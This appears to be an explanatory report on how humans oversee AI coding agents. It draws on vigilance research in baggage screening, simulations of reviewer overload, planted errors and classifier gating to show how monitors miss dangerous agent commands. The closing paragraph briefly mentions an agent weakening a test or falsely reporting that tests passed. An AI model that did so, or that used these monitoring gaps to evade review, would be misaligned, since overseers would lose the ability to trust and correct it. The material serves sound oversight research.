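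### How many plants a measurement takes

Even if plants do not improve detection, they can measure it, which ordinary work seldom allows because nobody knows which of the approved actions were harmful. To estimate a detection rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about this many plants:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Estimating a rate near 17% with a margin of 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 0.01, or about 54 plants. A margin of 5 points would take about 217. With four plants per session, one developer would need 14 sessions to reach 54. A team of 14 could do it in one session each, but that would estimate the team's rate and give almost no information about any one member's. Comparing the start of a session with the end would take a separate set of plants for each.

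Ranking individuals is harder. At the airport Buser studied, each screener had to see about 100 fictional threats for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that scores from two comparable sets of threats would have a correlation of about 0.7. Buser recommends at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener. That would take about 170 threats per screener, according to the formula that fitted the airport's data, or 43 of the developer's sessions with four threats in each.

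Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in agents' output and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak but usable evidence that a monitor is tired. Suppose an alert monitor catches 80% of planted errors and a tired one catches 40%, and that the monitor is equally likely to be either. A miss then raises the chance that the monitor is tired from 50% to 75%, which is enough to justify a ten-minute break but not a bad performance review. The trigger would be useless for monitors who catch only 17% of planted errors, because it would go off in nearly every session.

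Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also warn that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. A developer whose bonus depends on catching planted cases has a reason to learn what they look like, or to stop every action that might be one. Telling people about the planted cases in advance and reporting only team results would reduce resentment and the incentive to game the test, though neither step seems to have been tried with monitors of agents.

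False alarms are easier to measure because nearly all the ordinary prompts are harmless, and each session already includes almost 200 of them.

### Breaks and rotation

European airports are not allowed to keep a screener on X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch. The screener then has to take a ten-minute break or do a different job at the checkpoint. Buser believes the limit comes from laboratory research on vigilance, which began with Mackworth's clock, and not from studies of baggage screening.

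Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested breaks in 2020 with 71 professional screeners, who inspected images of bags for an hour on two occasions. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Half of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb on one occasion, and one in eight did on the other. In both groups, sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and then held steady. The breaks had no detectable effect on sensitivity, but people who worked without them reported more distress.

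This is good evidence that an hour of skilled inspection need not wear people out, but the conditions were favorable. Even in the harder version, one bag in eight contained a threat, and the software immediately told screeners whether they had caught it. Conditions in Wolfe's bursts were much the same. The experiment can't show what happens when harm is rare and nobody tells the monitor about a miss.

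Results from working airports are more mixed. Buser describes a study by Meuter and Lacherez of how well screeners caught fictional threats in sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they caught 94% of the threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At a slower pace, their detection rate did not decline. The system did not record false alarms, so the screeners may only have become less willing to raise an alarm, rather than worse at spotting threats.

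Buser's own field study followed 22 screeners for four months, in sessions of up to an hour, and covered about 250,000 images and more than 6,000 fictional threats. Again, detection fell over a session only under a heavy load. But screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and they averaged 35 minutes. The longest sessions therefore came from people who still felt fresh enough to continue, which could hide a decline that would appear if everyone worked the full hour.

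In both studies, pace mattered as much as time. A rate of 5.4 images a minute allows about 11 seconds per image, and a developer at that rate would get through 200 prompts in 37 minutes. The threshold may not carry over from reviewing images of bags to reviewing commands, but limiting how fast prompts arrive might protect a monitor better than limiting session length.

A break improves performance only if tiredness has reduced it. The screeners in the 2020 experiment showed no such decline, whereas Mackworth's participants did and recovered fully after half an hour's rest. A break would probably have helped Anthropic's testers if they caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts because they were tired. But if seeing 50 harmless commands had led them to expect another, a ten-minute break would not have changed that expectation.

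Bringing in a second developer at prompt 100 might solve both problems, since the newcomer is rested and hasn't just seen a hundred safe prompts. But the newcomer won't know which folders hold old builds and which hold payment records. Neither the European rule nor Buser's experiments separate the effect of changing jobs from that of resting, so the case for rotation is based mostly on common sense.

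### Why asking about everything can let more harm through

Many agents can ask for approval of every action, and it seems obvious that more checks are safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how this could fail. The simulated reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on how many actions the reviewer has already had to judge:

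r = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, load − capacity))

The reviewer is perfectly reliable until the load reaches capacity. Each further review then lowers reliability by the slope, down to the minimum, r_min. With a capacity of 25, a slope of 0.02 and a minimum of 0.2, reliability is 1.00 at the 25th review, 0.70 at the 40th and 0.30 (1 − 0.02 × 35) at the 60th. It stays at 0.20 from the 65th onwards.

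Each extra request therefore makes the reviewer less reliable for all the requests that follow. Suppose the developer behaves like this reviewer and harmful actions are equally likely at any point. If the developer reviewed all 200 prompts, they would catch about 38% of the harm. Now suppose software approves 160 prompts by itself and passes on 40, which contain 80% of the harm. The developer would catch 94% of the harm in those 40, or 75% of the total, even though the software lets a fifth of the harm through unseen. If the 40 prompts contained only 40% of the harm, the developer would still catch about as much as by reviewing all 200.

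Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding actions, with an AI model scoring how risky each one was. The guard, meaning the software that decides what to send to a person, escalated every action above a chosen score:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
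| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest share was below 100% in every case, but Turan says this follows from the assumed curve and is not a finding about people. Nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers of agents' actions. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue. Real reviewers would probably let more through at the start than the table suggests. If a short rest fully restored the reviewer after every 25 actions, escalating everything would be the safest policy.

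The 64% is not a suitable target either. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, compared with two in 200 for the developer. The best share to escalate could be far lower in the developer's case because there is so little harm to find.

The calculation is less encouraging with Anthropic's results. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, someone who reviews all 200 prompts would catch 8% of the dangerous commands. Someone who reviews only the 40 selected prompts would catch 17% of the 80% they contain, or about 14% of the total. The lighter load is still better, but most dangerous commands get through either way because people catch only 17% even when fresh. The lighter load might also make dangerous commands easier to spot, since they would make up 4% of the selected prompts instead of 1%, and people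 find targets more easily when they are less rare.

### Proposals for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues collect many of these ideas in a position paper. Their central claim is that overseeing agents wears away the attention and skill that oversight needs. They call for several measures together, some built into the agent's software and others adopted by the organisation that uses it. They did not test any of them. The table sets their main proposals beside the nearest evidence:

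| Proposal | Tests on people who oversee agents | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Anthropic used them to measure detection, not to improve it | Becker and colleagues' students found more of the targets that matched the plants |
| Enforced breaks | None apparent | No effect on detection in the 2020 baggage experiment |
| Shifts and rotation | None apparent | Airports use rotation, but Buser's studies do not isolate its effect |
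| Role separation | None apparent | People in Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator monitored well when they had no other task |
| Limits on what the agent may do without approval | Yan's participants set their own, and then approved more overreach when asked | Turan's simulation favours asking less often |
| Automated checks before human review | Anthropic compared a classifier with testers, but not the two working in sequence | |

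The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to testing planted errors as a remedy. People fixed more hidden defects after learning which of their first solutions had failed, though practice may also have helped.

Mitchell and colleagues use "role separation" to mean that the person who approves an action should not gain from its approval. The developer gains because each approval brings the repair closer. A colleague with no deadline would have less reason to approve a deletion without checking it properly. A dedicated monitor would also have no other task to attend to, but would know less about the code.

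Mitchell and colleagues argue that measures such as breaks, rotation and planted errors keep working even when a monitor's judgement fails, because they don't depend on that judgement. The argument is convincing for breaks that start automatically. A planted error can reveal that a monitor has stopped reading, but it helps only if someone acts on the result. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for approvals that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. This doesn't require planted errors, but a developer may also read faster because they have come to know the project.

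### What is left after a classifier decides

Anthropic's classifier lightens the review load further by deciding most cases itself. It caught 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. The nature of the remaining human work depends on which actions people still see.

A person could review the actions that the classifier allows. If the classifier stops 89% of the harm, the developer would see 0.22 harmful actions per session instead of two, or about one in 900 prompts. Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, the developer would catch one harmful action in roughly 90 sessions, and the low-prevalence effect could make catches even rarer. Hardly anyone would keep reading prompts when it catches so little harm.

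Alternatively, the person could see only the actions the classifier stops. An earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Combining that figure with the 89% catch rate gives fewer than three stopped actions per session, about two-thirds of them harmful, though this estimate is rough because the two figures come from different tests. Rarity and fatigue would no longer be a problem. But the developer could still override a correct block to finish the job, and nobody would review the 11% of harmful actions the classifier let through.

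Software also can't settle every case. Turan's guard had to escalate practically all the safe actions to avoid letting any dangerous one past. Turan asked an AI model to label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic one called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, but the gap shows how much the labels can depend on the risk a reviewer is willing to take. A person still has to decide how much risk to accept, preferably before the agent starts.

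People can also check results instead of commands. After the repair, they can test whether the payment service still handles refunds correctly, which is easier than predicting it from 200 separate approvals, as long as the agent could not do anything irreversible along the way. They can also check a sample of the actions the classifier allowed, including a few planted test cases to show whether the checking works. Mitchell and colleagues add that people should regularly do the underlying work without AI, because someone who no longer writes payment code will struggle to see what is wrong with it.

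The briefing would have to change along with the job. If a classifier reliably stops deletions, telling the developer to watch for them is less useful. The colleague's half-minute would be better spent on what the classifier handles badly, which might be a weakened test or a false report that all the tests have passed.
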